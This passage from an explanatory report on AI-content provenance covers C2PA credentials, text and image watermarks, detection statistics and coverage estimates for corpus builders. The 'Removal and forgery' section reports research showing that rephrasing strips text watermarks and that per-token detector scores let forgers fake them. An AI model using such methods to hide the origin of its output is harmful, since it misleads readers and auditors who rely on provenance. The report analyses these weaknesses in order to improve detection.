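Most pictures will have no credential, but a builder can recover some of those that websites removed. C2PA lets signers register a watermark or fingerprint of a picture, which a builder can use to look up the original manifest in an online store. The recovered manifest describes the file the signer registered, not the resized copy in the builder's collection, and Nemecek and colleagues warn that attackers can construct pictures that match the fingerprint of someone else's picture. A recovered AI label is still worth using, but builders should not trust a picture more because its recovered manifest lists a camera as the source.

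## Testing text and media for watermarks

Text extraction usually removes a web page's content credential but leaves any watermark in the text, because the watermark is in the choice of words. A program with the generator's secret key can test whether a passage's word choices match the key more closely than chance would explain, even if somebody has copied the passage to another site.

### How a key replaces chance

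A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a program uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Either word would suit the reader, so the program can use a random number to choose between them.

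With a watermark, the program computes that number from a secret key and the last few words. The number looks random to anyone without the key, but the provider can compute it again later and check whether the text fits. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* compares this evidence to coin tosses. An ordinary coin has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching a secret list of 12 tosses exactly.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the idea in 2022, while working at OpenAI. Google added a text watermark to its Gemini chatbot in 2024. OpenAI reportedly decided against one for ChatGPT that year, partly because it might reduce use, according to Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*.

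### A tournament between three words

Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, chooses each word through a knockout tournament. Suppose a chatbot has written "In winter the bees stay". For the next word, the model gives "warm" a probability of 50%, "close" 30% and "inside" 20%.

From the key and the preceding words (four tokens in the published version), the program computes a 0 or a 1 for each candidate in each round. A tournament with two rounds might look like this:

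| Candidate | Model's probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 50% | 0 | 1 | 36.25% |
| close | 30% | 1 | 0 | 20.25% |
| inside | 20% | 1 | 1 | 43.5% |

1. The program draws four entrants using the model's probabilities. The same word can enter more than once, so the draw might be "warm", "close", "warm", "inside".
2. In round 1, "close" beats the first "warm" and "inside" beats the second, because a 1 beats a 0. The program settles ties at random.
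3. In round 2, "inside" beats "close".
4. The chatbot writes "inside".

A different draw could have produced a different winner. Over all possible draws, each round multiplies a word's probability by

1 + *g* − *G*

where *g* is the word's own 0 or 1 and *G* is the total probability of all the words with a 1. In round 1, *G* is 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5, so "inside" rises from 0.2 to 0.3, "close" rises to 0.45 and "warm" falls to 0.25. In round 2, *G* is 0.25 + 0.3, or 0.55, and "inside" rises to 0.3 × 1.45, which is 0.435. The published system has 30 rounds. A real tournament of that size would need over a billion entrants, so the program applies the formula instead.

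Different preceding words give different 0s and 1s, so "warm" may be the word whose probability rises. Averaged over all possible keys, the three probabilities return to 50%, 30% and 20%, so readers don't notice a change in style. Anthropic notes that Google tested this on live Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

### From a score to a verdict

The detector recomputes the 0s and 1s for the words in a text and averages them. It needs the key but not the model. For a text of *T* tokens and a watermark with *m* rounds,

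score = (sum of all the 0s and 1s) / (*T* × *m*)

In the example, "inside" contributed two 1s. Unmarked text should score about 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 / √(*Tm*), so longer unmarked texts tend to score closer to 0.5. The developer picks a threshold above 0.5, which determines the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector reports as marked.

Suppose a watermark with 30 rounds raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.52, and the threshold lets through 1% of unmarked texts at each length. A normal approximation gives these results:

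| Length in tokens | Standard deviation of an unmarked text's score | Share of marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0129 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 45% |
| 200 | 0.0065 | 78% |
| 400 | 0.0046 | 98% |

I chose the gap of 0.02 for illustration, but published results are in a similar range.

OpenAI's detector for its textGrain watermark found about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones at a 1% target, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

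Developers tend to report that their own method works best. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *TextSeal* that the watermark they developed at Meta beats SynthID-Text. Mistral reports detecting 91% to 95% of 256-token texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and a newer version of TextSeal. Each company chose its own test texts and settings, so these rankings may not hold for web pages.

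### Code, facts and edited text

The key can only influence a choice if the model has more than one plausible word. In the first round of SynthID-Text, the word that the chatbot writes has an expected value of

½ + (1 − Σ*p*²) / 4

where Σ*p*² is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the three words about bees, Σ*p*² is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38, and the expected value is 0.655. If the model is 99% sure that "Principia" comes before "Mathematica" and has one alternative, the expected value is only 0.505. Much of a computer program or a list of dates is like the second case, so even a long one may carry little signal.

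The same dependence appears in Gumbel-max, the method Aaronson proposed. It gives each candidate a number *R* between 0 and 1, again computed from the key and the preceding words, and favours candidates with high numbers. The detector adds up −ln(1 − *R*) for the words actually written. Sander and colleagues show that the expected total is *T* for unmarked text and at least

*T* + 0.645*H*

for marked text, where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how much freedom the model had over the whole passage. They also give the exact distribution of the total for unmarked text. A developer can therefore calculate the threshold for any false positive rate instead of estimating it from a sample of human writing.

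How much of a watermark a chatbot's editing leaves depends on the task. If the beekeeper asks Claude to correct her grammar, nearly all the words remain hers, and Anthropic expects that the corrections may be too few to detect. If she writes in Polish and asks for an English translation, Claude chooses every word, so the page carries a full watermark even though all the knowledge in it is hers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that companies that have Claude clean up their press releases could also end up with marked text. A dataset builder who drops every marked page will therefore lose some human work even if the detector makes no mistakes.

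Human edits weaken the watermark. Changing one token spoils its score and the scores of the next four tokens, because their 0s and 1s depend on it. If someone changes a random share *q* of the tokens, about (1 − *q*)⁵ of the scores survive, which is 59% when *q* is 10% and 24% when *q* is 25%. In the 400-token example above, detection would fall from 98% to 60% with a tenth of the tokens changed, and to 10% with a quarter changed.

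OpenAI measured a similar decline for textGrain. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that includes an interview with textGrain's first author, Li Xiang, gives figures for 400-token texts of 92% before editing, 66% with a tenth of the words replaced by synonyms, and 17% with a quarter replaced. Li warns that settings tuned on English need adjusting for Chinese, so a detector's English results may be a poor guide to its performance on the rest of a multilingual corpus.

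Unmarked text around a marked passage also dilutes the signal. If 400 marked tokens sit in a page of 4,000, the gap in the example shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002 and the detector finds only 17% of such pages. TextSeal's detector searches for marked stretches within a page, and Sander and colleagues report that its confidence stayed high when marked text made up a tenth of the document. The detector works best with an estimate of how much choice the generator had at each word, but this requires running a second language model over the text, which would take a lot of computation for billions of pages.

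### Pictures and sound

Image watermarking commonly uses two neural networks. One makes tiny changes across the whole picture, and developers train the other to recognise those changes after compression, cropping or resizing.

OpenAI has added Google's SynthID watermark to its images since May 2026 and to supported audio since July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The images also carry credentials. Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's public checking page, and developers can send files through an API. The service recognises only material from OpenAI's tools. OpenAI limits usage, but organisations can apply for higher limits, which the builder of a large image dataset would need.

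Developers usually have to estimate a neural detector's false positive rate by testing it on unmarked pictures. Nemecek and colleagues tried 500, which is far too few to establish a low rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would have to test about three million unmarked pictures without a false alarm. These should be ordinary web pictures, including scans, logos and heavily compressed photographs. A builder should run the detector before resizing the pictures, since every extra change may weaken the watermark.

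### Who marks text, and who can check it

Three of the best-known chatbots mark at least some of their text as of December 2026, largely because of a new EU duty.

| Generator | Text that carries a watermark | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Output of supported models worldwide, including through cloud companies | Eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and some companies that need to check their own Claude output |
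| Gemini | The chatbot's output, since 2024 | Journalists, researchers and media professionals on a waiting list |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Output for eligible users in the EU, since October 2026 | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks. Six of the older ones, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark text reliably if a customer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. If the model always picks the most likely word, the watermark key can't influence the choice. Text that Claude wrote before Anthropic added the watermark has no watermark.

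Bergmann (2026) observes in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that Google's watermark has attracted little controversy, even though Gemini now has a billion users. The table's entry for the watermark's detector is less certain than the others because it relies on a report by mvidmar, a newsletter writer, that Google's checking portal was still in early access in May 2026.

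OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October and planned to introduce it in the EU over the following weeks. Outside the EU, only customers who use certain models through the API can switch it on. The detector reports whether it finds OpenAI's mark and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

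Each detector works only for its own provider's key, so a negative result from Anthropic's doesn't rule out Gemini's watermark. A university group might qualify for access to all three detectors, but permission to check documents in a trial is much narrower than permission to check billions. The companies are better placed, since Anthropic can search its own training data for Claude's watermark, although it would need Google's cooperation to search for Gemini's.

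InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has released the SynthID-Text code for use with open models. The code doesn't include the key for Gemini's text, but developers can choose their own key to watermark their synthetic data, which they could then recognise if it turned up in a later crawl.

### Testing ten billion documents

Suppose that a builder does get access to all three detectors and has ten billion documents, slightly more than the Olmo 3 team had left after deduplication. If a quarter are machine-written, close to the estimate by Visokay and colleagues for recent web pages, then 7.5 billion are human. With a false positive rate of α for each test and *k* keys, the number of human documents lost is

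7.5 billion × (1 − (1 − α)ᵏ)

At a false positive rate of 1%, a single test would remove 75 million human documents, and tests with all three keys would remove 223 million. If 200 million documents in the corpus carried a mark, the builder using all three keys would discard more human documents than marked ones. With ten providers, the loss would rise to 717 million human documents.

A stricter threshold reduces these losses but misses more watermarked text, especially in short documents. The last three columns below use the same hypothetical watermark as before.

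| False positive rate per test | Human documents lost, one key | Human documents lost, three keys | Marked texts found at 200 tokens | At 400 tokens | At 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75 million | 223 million | 78% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 million | 22.5 million | 50% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 7,500 | 22,500 | 5% | 36% | 98.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 7 or 8 | 22 or 23 | 0.2% | 5% | 82% |

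Testing only documents of at least 1,000 tokens therefore lets a builder set a false positive rate of one in a million and still find nearly all the fully marked ones. The minimum length doesn't by itself make a false positive less likely for any document tested, provided that the detector adjusts its threshold for length.

With one fixed cut-off, by contrast, a detector's false positive rate falls as the text gets longer. In the example, a cut-off of 0.515 gives a rate of 12% at 50 tokens, 1% at 200 and about one in ten million at 1,000. Most of the human text wrongly discarded would therefore be short. Builders should ask for the probability behind each result as well as the verdict, although OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it finds a mark.

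Losing 3% of human documents may be tolerable for someone assembling a corpus who has already discarded most of the web as spam or duplicates. Someone deciding whether to accuse a student of cheating would need a much lower error rate. The watermark test's errors are also unlikely to depend on how well the author writes English, whereas the open Pangram classifier made far more mistakes on bilingual pages than on English ones.

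Errors cluster around text that appears in many documents, because the same words always produce the same score with the same key. If a standard licence text or a well-known prayer happens to exceed the threshold, the detector will flag every copy. A builder can find these errors by looking at the passages flagged most often. A phrase that recurs within a page can also distort the page's score, so the detector should count it only once.

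Short pages are easier to judge together. Suppose a site has 50 pages of 100 tokens each. One page gives little evidence. In the example, though, the 5,000 tokens together would score more than 15 standard deviations above chance if all of them carried the mark, and nearly 8 if half did. The builder could then review the site as a whole. This only works if the pages differ, since 50 copies of one page provide no more evidence than one.

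The order of processing also matters. If a content farm has a chatbot lightly rewrite the beekeeper's article, deduplication might keep only the farm's version, and a watermark filter might then remove that version too. Testing before deduplication lets the builder keep the unmarked copy. The test also has to come before any model rewrites the text for training, since rewriting replaces the words that carry the watermark.

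### Removal and forgery

Someone who wants to remove a text watermark has a good chance of succeeding. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested two watermarking methods, each with one key and with two, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The watermarked texts averaged 360 tokens. The detector missed between 70% and 95% of them, depending on the watermark, after someone without access to it had rephrased them automatically. It missed between 1.5% and 34% after a tenth of the tokens were changed.

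Forgery, which puts a provider's watermark on text that its model didn't write, was much harder. It worked on at most 0.4% of texts without a detector, and on at most 1.1% with a detector that returned only yes or no. When the detector returned a score for every token, forgery worked on up to 79% of texts, and rephrasing removed the watermark from nearly all of them. A corpus builder needs only one result for each document, so providers could offer large-scale checks without revealing token scores.

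Milis and colleagues also propose a watermark with two keys, one public and one private. Anyone could test for the public half of the watermark. A forger who relied on that half would strengthen the public signal but not the private one, and the provider could detect the imbalance. The strongest forgeries passed the provider's first check on almost every text, but checking for this imbalance caught most of them.

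Someone could hurt a corpus builder by forging watermarks to get a rival's writing excluded. The seller of the mite remedy can't alter the beekeeper's own page, but she could publish watermarked copies and hope that deduplication keeps one instead of the original. A builder who checks watermarked pages more closely, instead of deleting them automatically, is less exposed to this.

A watermark's resistance to editing depends partly on how much the key controls the choice of words. Under ordinary Gumbel-max, the key fully determines each word, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. TextGrain leaves some of the choice to chance to keep answers varied. In Li's simplified example, a model is equally likely to describe the weather as warm or cold. Half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%.

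Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that this design has a cost. They consider a long text of *n* tokens in which a share *n*⁻ᵖ of the positions still carry the mark after editing, and in which the model has a probability of about *n*⁻ᑫ of choosing something other than its favourite word. Detection is possible when

- 2*p* + *q* < 1 for Gumbel-max
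- 2*p* + 2*q* < 1 for textGrain in its basic form

In a text of 10,000 tokens where the model has a 10% chance of choosing a word other than the most likely one, so that *q* is ¼, Gumbel-max needs about 3% of the positions to survive and textGrain about 10%, ignoring constant factors. The proof concerns very long texts, so it's only a rough guide to ordinary web pages. A different watermark constructed in the same paper preserves as much variety as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not, which suggests that future versions could narrow the gap with Gumbel-max.

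### Traces in a model trained on marked text

A watermark can leave a trace in a model that trains on marked text. In the earlier example, the key more than doubled the probability of "inside" after one phrase. As long as the provider keeps the same key, its model remains more likely to write "inside" after that phrase. Another model that trains on enough of this output learns some of the word biases the key creates, and somebody with the key can look for them in the new model's writing.

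In 2024, a team led by Tom Sander called this effect radioactivity. They fine-tuned models on instructions and answers, some of them watermarked. With full access to the fine-tuned model, they could detect the watermark's trace even when only 5% of the training text was marked. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests.

The 2026 work on TextSeal extends the finding to distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, including its written reasoning. Sander and colleagues report that the smaller model inherits a detectable trace. A company could test for this trace to check whether a competitor had trained on its model's output without permission.

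The trace could help someone auditing a corpus find marked text that document tests missed, because it combines evidence from many passages that are too short to test individually. It wouldn't show which documents were marked. It's also unclear how well the test would work after training on ordinary web text, where marked pages might make up a small share and come from several providers with different keys. Marked text is far more concentrated in fine-tuning and distillation data.

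### Watermarked benchmarks

The same effect can reveal whether a model has trained on leaked test questions. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, also by a team led by Sander, describes the procedure. Before releasing a benchmark, its developers have a language model reword each question, adding a watermark but keeping the meaning. Later, they run the questions through a suspect model, record which word it predicts at each position, and score those predictions with the key. A model that has never seen the questions should match the key no more often than expected by chance.

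To test this, the team trained models with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens, deliberately including marked questions. The rewording left the benchmarks about as useful as before. When training on the marked questions had raised a model's score on a set of easy science questions by five percentage points, the trace was strong enough that chance alone would produce one like it only about one time in a thousand. That is strong evidence about one model, but a benchmark developer who used this threshold to check 1,000 models that weren't trained on the benchmark should expect to wrongly accuse about one of them.

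Unlike a canary string, the watermark stays with questions when somebody copies them, although translation or thorough paraphrasing would remove it. A corpus builder could do little with the key before training, because a 40-token question is too short to test on its own. The method works on a finished model because it pools evidence from hundreds or thousands of questions. Benchmark developers can't add a watermark to copies already in circulation, so they would have to release reworded versions and wait for models trained after that release.

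## Estimating how much content carries a usable mark

Credentials and watermarks only help a corpus builder if somebody added one, nothing has removed it since, and the builder can read it. Coverage is the share of relevant content that meets all three conditions, so it is a product:

coverage = share marked at creation × share of those marks that survive × share of the survivors that the builder can detect

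Whether a mark survives depends on the route the file takes to the builder. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mark's durability as the probability of recovering it after the changes that files typically go through on a given route. A laboratory test with a fixed list of distortions doesn't measure this. An average over all routes can also mislead. If half of all marked pictures go to platforms that remove every mark and half go to sites that remove none, average survival is 50%, which is wrong for both groups. A builder should therefore estimate coverage separately for each source.

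### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 items and 400 of them are machine-made. The generators mark 60% of those (240 items), 70% of the marks survive (168), and the builder detects 80% of the surviving marks (about 134). Overall coverage is 33.6% of the machine-made items.

If the builder deletes those 134 items and makes no mistakes, 266 machine-made items remain among 866, or 31%. In general, if a share *p* of the corpus is machine-made and coverage is *c*, the share left after filtering is

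*p* × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

| Overall coverage | Machine-made share after filtering |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 33.6% | 31% |
| 62.5% | 20% |
| 83.3% | 10% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 98.5% | 1% |

The percentages in the example are invented, but the arithmetic shows how hard it is to reach high coverage. A perfect detector would only lower the share of content without a usable mark from 31% to 28%. If every generator marked its output and nothing else improved, that share would fall to 23%. Three equal factors would each have to be almost 97% to reach 90% coverage.

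### How much content gets a mark

Most of the large image generators now add some kind of mark. According to a July guide from IPTC (2026), OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all put content credentials in their AI-generated content. By August, 82 organisations had signed the part of an EU code of practice that commits providers to marking, as The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026) reports.

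A company's commitment to C2PA doesn't guarantee that its files carry credentials. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but pictures and videos from meta.ai didn't seem to have credentials when Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, audited them for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026). IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) explains that Meta records the AI origin in an ordinary metadata field, using the same vocabulary as a credential but no signature. A builder who looks only for credentials would miss these pictures.

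Whether a file carries a mark can also depend on how someone saves it. OpenAI stated that all videos from its Sora app carried credentials. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* confirmed this for a video saved with the app's download button, but found no credential when the video was saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as". *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* reported finding no credentials even in ordinary downloads. These differences make it hard to give a single percentage for how much of such a generator's output is marked.

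Marks on text come mainly from the watermarks in Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Microsoft (2026) also describes a text watermark for Copilot that covers chat answers and text the model writes directly into documents. The EU code requires a watermark only on texts longer than 200 tokens, according to *Watermarking* (2026). Many comments and product reviews are shorter than that.

People who run open-weight models on their own computers can avoid marks altogether. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists this among the cases where provenance schemes fail. The developer can include watermarking code with the model, but a user can delete it.

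Machine-written text from before marking began also lacks a mark. Suppose people had published the same amount of machine-written text every month since January 2023, and every provider had started marking in August 2026. By the end of 2026, about 10% of that text would carry a mark (five months of output out of 48). Growth in machine-written text would raise that figure, and providers that started late would lower it. The archives that supplied Olmo 3's training data end in 2024, before Claude or ChatGPT had a text watermark, so hardly any of their machine-written text could be marked.

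Marks on human work are rarer. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that can sign pictures, but IPTC's guide describes most of them as high-end models or products for news organisations. Phones could matter much more. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones were the first Pixels to add credentials to every photo from the built-in camera app. Jetstream Blog reports that Google planned to extend this to the Pixel 8 and 9 in 2026. Samsung's Galaxy S25 instead adds credentials to pictures edited with AI. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27* found traces of an authentication feature in a test version of the iPhone's software in August 2026, but the feature didn't appear to use C2PA's format.

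### Why publishers hold back

A publisher that wants to sign its pictures under its own name needs an identity certificate, which costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, according to IPTC. The engineering costs more. Newsrooms have to build signing into their publishing systems, and a site that makes several sizes of each picture has to sign every one. IPTC lists seven commercial products for this work, but only one has built-in support for the method IPTC recommends.

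Publishers gain little from attaching credentials so far. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, researchers showed news previews to 6,114 people and found that a provenance label made pictures seem more transparent and credible. But few readers see such a label, because browsers don't display credentials without an extension and only some sites, such as LinkedIn, display them on their own pages. A publisher would pay the full cost now for a benefit that depends on what browsers and platforms do later. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) attributes the format's slow progress to this lack of coordination.

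Publishers that do sign may still discard much of a picture's history. A credential can reveal where and when a photographer took a picture, which could endanger a source, and few tools can yet remove individual details properly. IPTC therefore advises publishers to remove all existing credentials just before publication and add a new one containing only the information they are willing to vouch for. This is sensible for a newsroom, but it leaves dataset builders with a publisher's statement instead of a signed record that goes back to the camera.

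### What websites do to marks

In October 2025, reporters generated a video with Sora, checked that its credential named OpenAI, and posted it on eight major social platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that none of the platforms kept the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to open. The test was small, with one video per platform.

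Indicator has run two larger tests of whether platforms label AI content. In the first, published the same month, five platforms labelled 169 of Indicator's 516 posts. In the second, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, the highest share. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

These percentages don't measure whether credentials survive, because a platform can read a credential, show a label, and then remove the credential from the file that visitors download. LinkedIn does this, according to IPTC, so a dataset builder who collected only the pictures from LinkedIn would find no credentials in them. Saving the label with the picture would help, but CommonPool's builders kept only the image link and the alt text.

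The audit is more useful as a warning about detection. Indicator posted files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and platforms still missed many of them, partly because of incompatible formats. IPTC found that Instagram seemed to read Meta's plain metadata field but not credentials, while LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both, but it recognised OpenAI's credentials and not Google's, which are more complex. Builders should test a validator on newly generated files from each major generator before relying on it.

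News sites are a better test than social platforms because publishers control their own pages. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) takes the main image from up to 20 recent articles on each site and checks for embedded metadata. In November 2026, about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54%) had a content credential, up from 0.22% in July.

The survey doesn't show whether a publisher removed a credential or never had one, so its result reflects both how often credentials are created and how often they survive. Ordinary photo metadata gives a rough idea of survival alone. Agencies and photographers have long embedded names and copyright notices, but 89.3% of the images in September 2026 had no embedded metadata, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026). If nearly all the images originally had some metadata, only about a tenth kept any. If credentials survive about as often, roughly 5% of these images would have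 had one before publication. Both assumptions are uncertain, but the estimate suggests that news sites lose far more credentials than they display.

Metadata on editorial images hasn't become more common over time. A 2018 survey by the company IMATAG found none on 80% of them. Some individual publishers have changed, though. The share of images with a credit rose from 0% in 2019 to 95% in 2026 at USA Today, and fell from 31% to 0% at the Washington Post. The 2019 and 2026 surveys sampled images differently, and the newer method should make publishers look better, so the falls are more reliable than most of the rises. Across four survey runs in 2026, nine publishers started embedding metadata and eighteen stopped.

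Delivery networks, which store copies of a site's images around the world and often compress them, are one cause of lost credentials. Cloudflare offers a setting that preserves credentials when it resizes images. About 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's services, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials*. But the setting applies to only one of the company's products, and PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) explains that websites have to turn it on.

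Publishers' own systems probably account for much of the metadata loss, which delivery networks can't fully explain. IPTC's *CDN analysis* found ordinary photo metadata in 7.4% of the images that came through Cloudflare and in only 12.8% of images with no identifiable delivery network.

### Documents and text

Microsoft's Copilot can attach a credential to a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file that it creates, but Microsoft warns that the file may lose it when edited. The C2PA standard doesn't yet support the way people edit Office files, often with several people working at once. The credential is therefore most likely to survive on unedited files, and people usually edit a draft before publishing it.

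Microsoft therefore adds a second marker, an identification code inside the file that remains when the file is edited in Microsoft's own programs. The code doesn't show which parts AI wrote or how much. A builder who removed every file with the code could lose a long report because Copilot had helped with one paragraph. Converting the file to another format can also remove the code.

Edwards (2026) points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that copying text into a new document removes all metadata attached to the original file. A watermark in the words would survive copying, but not necessarily editing.

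### Losses in the builder's own tools

There doesn't seem to be a published test of how many credentials the common corpus-building programs remove, but the format makes the outcome fairly predictable. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) notes that even a one-bit change detaches a credential from its file. When a program shrinks a photograph, the credential is lost if the program writes only the new pixels, and the hash no longer matches if the program copies the credential across.

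Text extraction also removes credentials. A dataset of links avoids this problem at first, but anyone who downloads and resizes the pictures will lose the credentials.

A builder can measure this loss by collecting a few hundred new files with valid credentials directly from several generators and cameras, running them through the whole pipeline, and counting how many still pass. If none of 300 pass, the true survival rate is very probably below 1%. Checking credentials on the raw files, before the pipeline processes them, avoids the loss.

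### What a builder can detect

Anyone can run a validator on a credential, so the third factor in the formula can be close to 100% for credentials that survive. Watermarks are harder to check because most need the provider's own detector.

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies that make generative AI tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven didn't appear to have one. Of the six that did, only one recognised every image from its own company's generator.

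Most corpus builders can't detect any text watermarks. The EU code allows providers to limit detector access to verified experts while text detection remains less reliable. It also requires detectors from different providers to work together by February 2027, which should reduce the effort for those with access.

Estimating coverage takes more than access to a detector. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) argues that a detector should report its score, threshold and expected false positive rate, along with the kinds and lengths of text for which these figures hold. Without this information, a builder who finds a watermark in 2% of documents can't work out how many marked documents the detector missed.

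### The measurements so far

| Date | Test | Result | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The Washington Post posted a Sora video on eight platforms | No platform kept the credential | Survival |
| October 2025 | Indicator published 516 AI posts on five platforms | Platforms labelled 33% | Marking and the platforms' own detection |
| March 2026 | Indicator posted more than 200 AI images and videos | Platforms labelled between 14% and 67% | Marking and the platforms' own detection |
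| July 2026 | IPTC checked 6,845 news images | 0.22% had a credential | Marking and survival |
| August 2026 | Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies | Six had one, and one of those caught all its company's images | Detection |
| November 2026 | IPTC checked 7,350 news images | 0.54% had a credential | Marking and survival |

All of these tests took place before December 2026, when the EU's marking duty took full effect, so the next round may look better.

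The results can't be multiplied together, because each test used different content. IPTC's percentages also count all images, including ordinary photographs, while a builder who wants to remove synthetic pictures needs the share of machine-made images that carry a mark. In July, OpenAI had signed six of the 6,845 images in the sample. If 1% of the sample were machine-made, those six would represent coverage of about 9%. If 5% were machine-made, coverage would be less than 2%. A few pictures signed by Adobe or Canva may also have been synthetic, but they wouldn't change the estimate much.

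Credentials probably cover a few per cent of content on news sites and close to none on social platforms. Image watermarks could cover much more, since they can survive some changes that destroy a credential, and both Google and OpenAI use them. Nobody appears to have published a measurement for the open web.

### Recovering lost credentials

C2PA acknowledges that its format does not prevent anyone from removing a credential completely. Its main remedy is an online store where a builder can look up a lost credential by the picture's watermark or fingerprint.

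Suppose that a share *s* of credentials survive and that the builder can recover a share *r* of the rest. Survival rises to

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

In the worked example, recovering half of the lost marks would raise survival from 70% to 85% and coverage from 34% to 41%. The corpus would still be 28% machine-made after filtering. Recovery adds more coverage on websites that remove every mark, where the same success rate would raise it from zero to 24%.

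Recovery can't help with pictures that never had a mark, and it is hard to do at scale. C2PA's rules require a validator to query every registered watermarking service, because each uses its own method. Checking 100 million pictures against ten services would take a billion queries. IPTC describes a possible shortcut in which signers add a second, openly readable watermark that identifies the right service. The specification doesn't yet include this shortcut, and anyone who wants to remove an open watermark can study how it works.

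Fingerprints and watermarks can also produce false matches. IPTC recommends storing a small copy of the original picture so that a checker can compare it with the matched picture. Builders who only want to know whether AI made a picture will often find it simpler to test directly for the generator's watermark, without searching the database.

### Classifiers for unmarked content

Classifiers can flag machine-made content that never had a mark. In the worked example, filtering by marks left 266 machine-made and 600 human items. Suppose these are English web pages and the builder runs the open Pangram classifier on them. At the 72% catch rate and 4.5% false alarm rate that Visokay and colleagues measured, it would remove 191 of the machine-made pages and 27 of the human ones, cutting the machine-made share from 31% to about 11%.

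The classifier alone would do better than the marks did. Used on the original 1,000 pages, it would leave a set that is 16% machine-made. However, it would also remove 27 human pages, while filtering by good marks should remove almost none.

The results are much worse for other languages. If the classifier's 36% catch rate for non-English texts and 28.5% false alarm rate for bilingual pages applied to the pages left in the example, the builder would lose 171 of the 600 human pages and still have a corpus that was 28% machine-made. The newer commercial version of Pangram raises far fewer false alarms, so false alarms may soon matter less for builders who can afford it. But it may still miss unusual kinds of text. Indicator reported in June 2026 that Pangram often misclassified chatbot-written verse.

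Better training can't remove every error. Text classifiers look for differences between how people and models write, and *Watermarking* describes their limits in terms of the total variation distance. This is the largest possible difference between the probability that a human text falls in some category and the probability that a machine text does. For any classifier,

catch rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

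If the total variation distance between human and machine-written text is 0.9, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 91% of machine-written ones. The distance shrinks as models write more like people. A watermark increases it again for anyone who has the key.

An image classifier's error rate can depend heavily on the test. Jia and colleagues compare published results for many methods. One of the newest, CoDA, correctly classified 95.9% of the images in a standard benchmark. Its accuracy fell to 91.0% on pictures from generators it hadn't seen and to 77.7% on unfamiliar subject matter. SAFE, a 2025 method, scored almost the same as CoDA on the benchmark but only 58.6% on unfamiliar subjects. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced test.

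Pictures from the web have often gone through further changes. In one test, a method called DRCT scored 89.6% overall but 64.3% on re-digitised images (those captured again, for example by photographing a screen). If CoDA made errors equally often on real and generated pictures, a builder using it would lose 4 million out of 100 million genuine photographs even at its benchmark accuracy, and 22 million at its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects.

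### Why a missing mark is weak evidence

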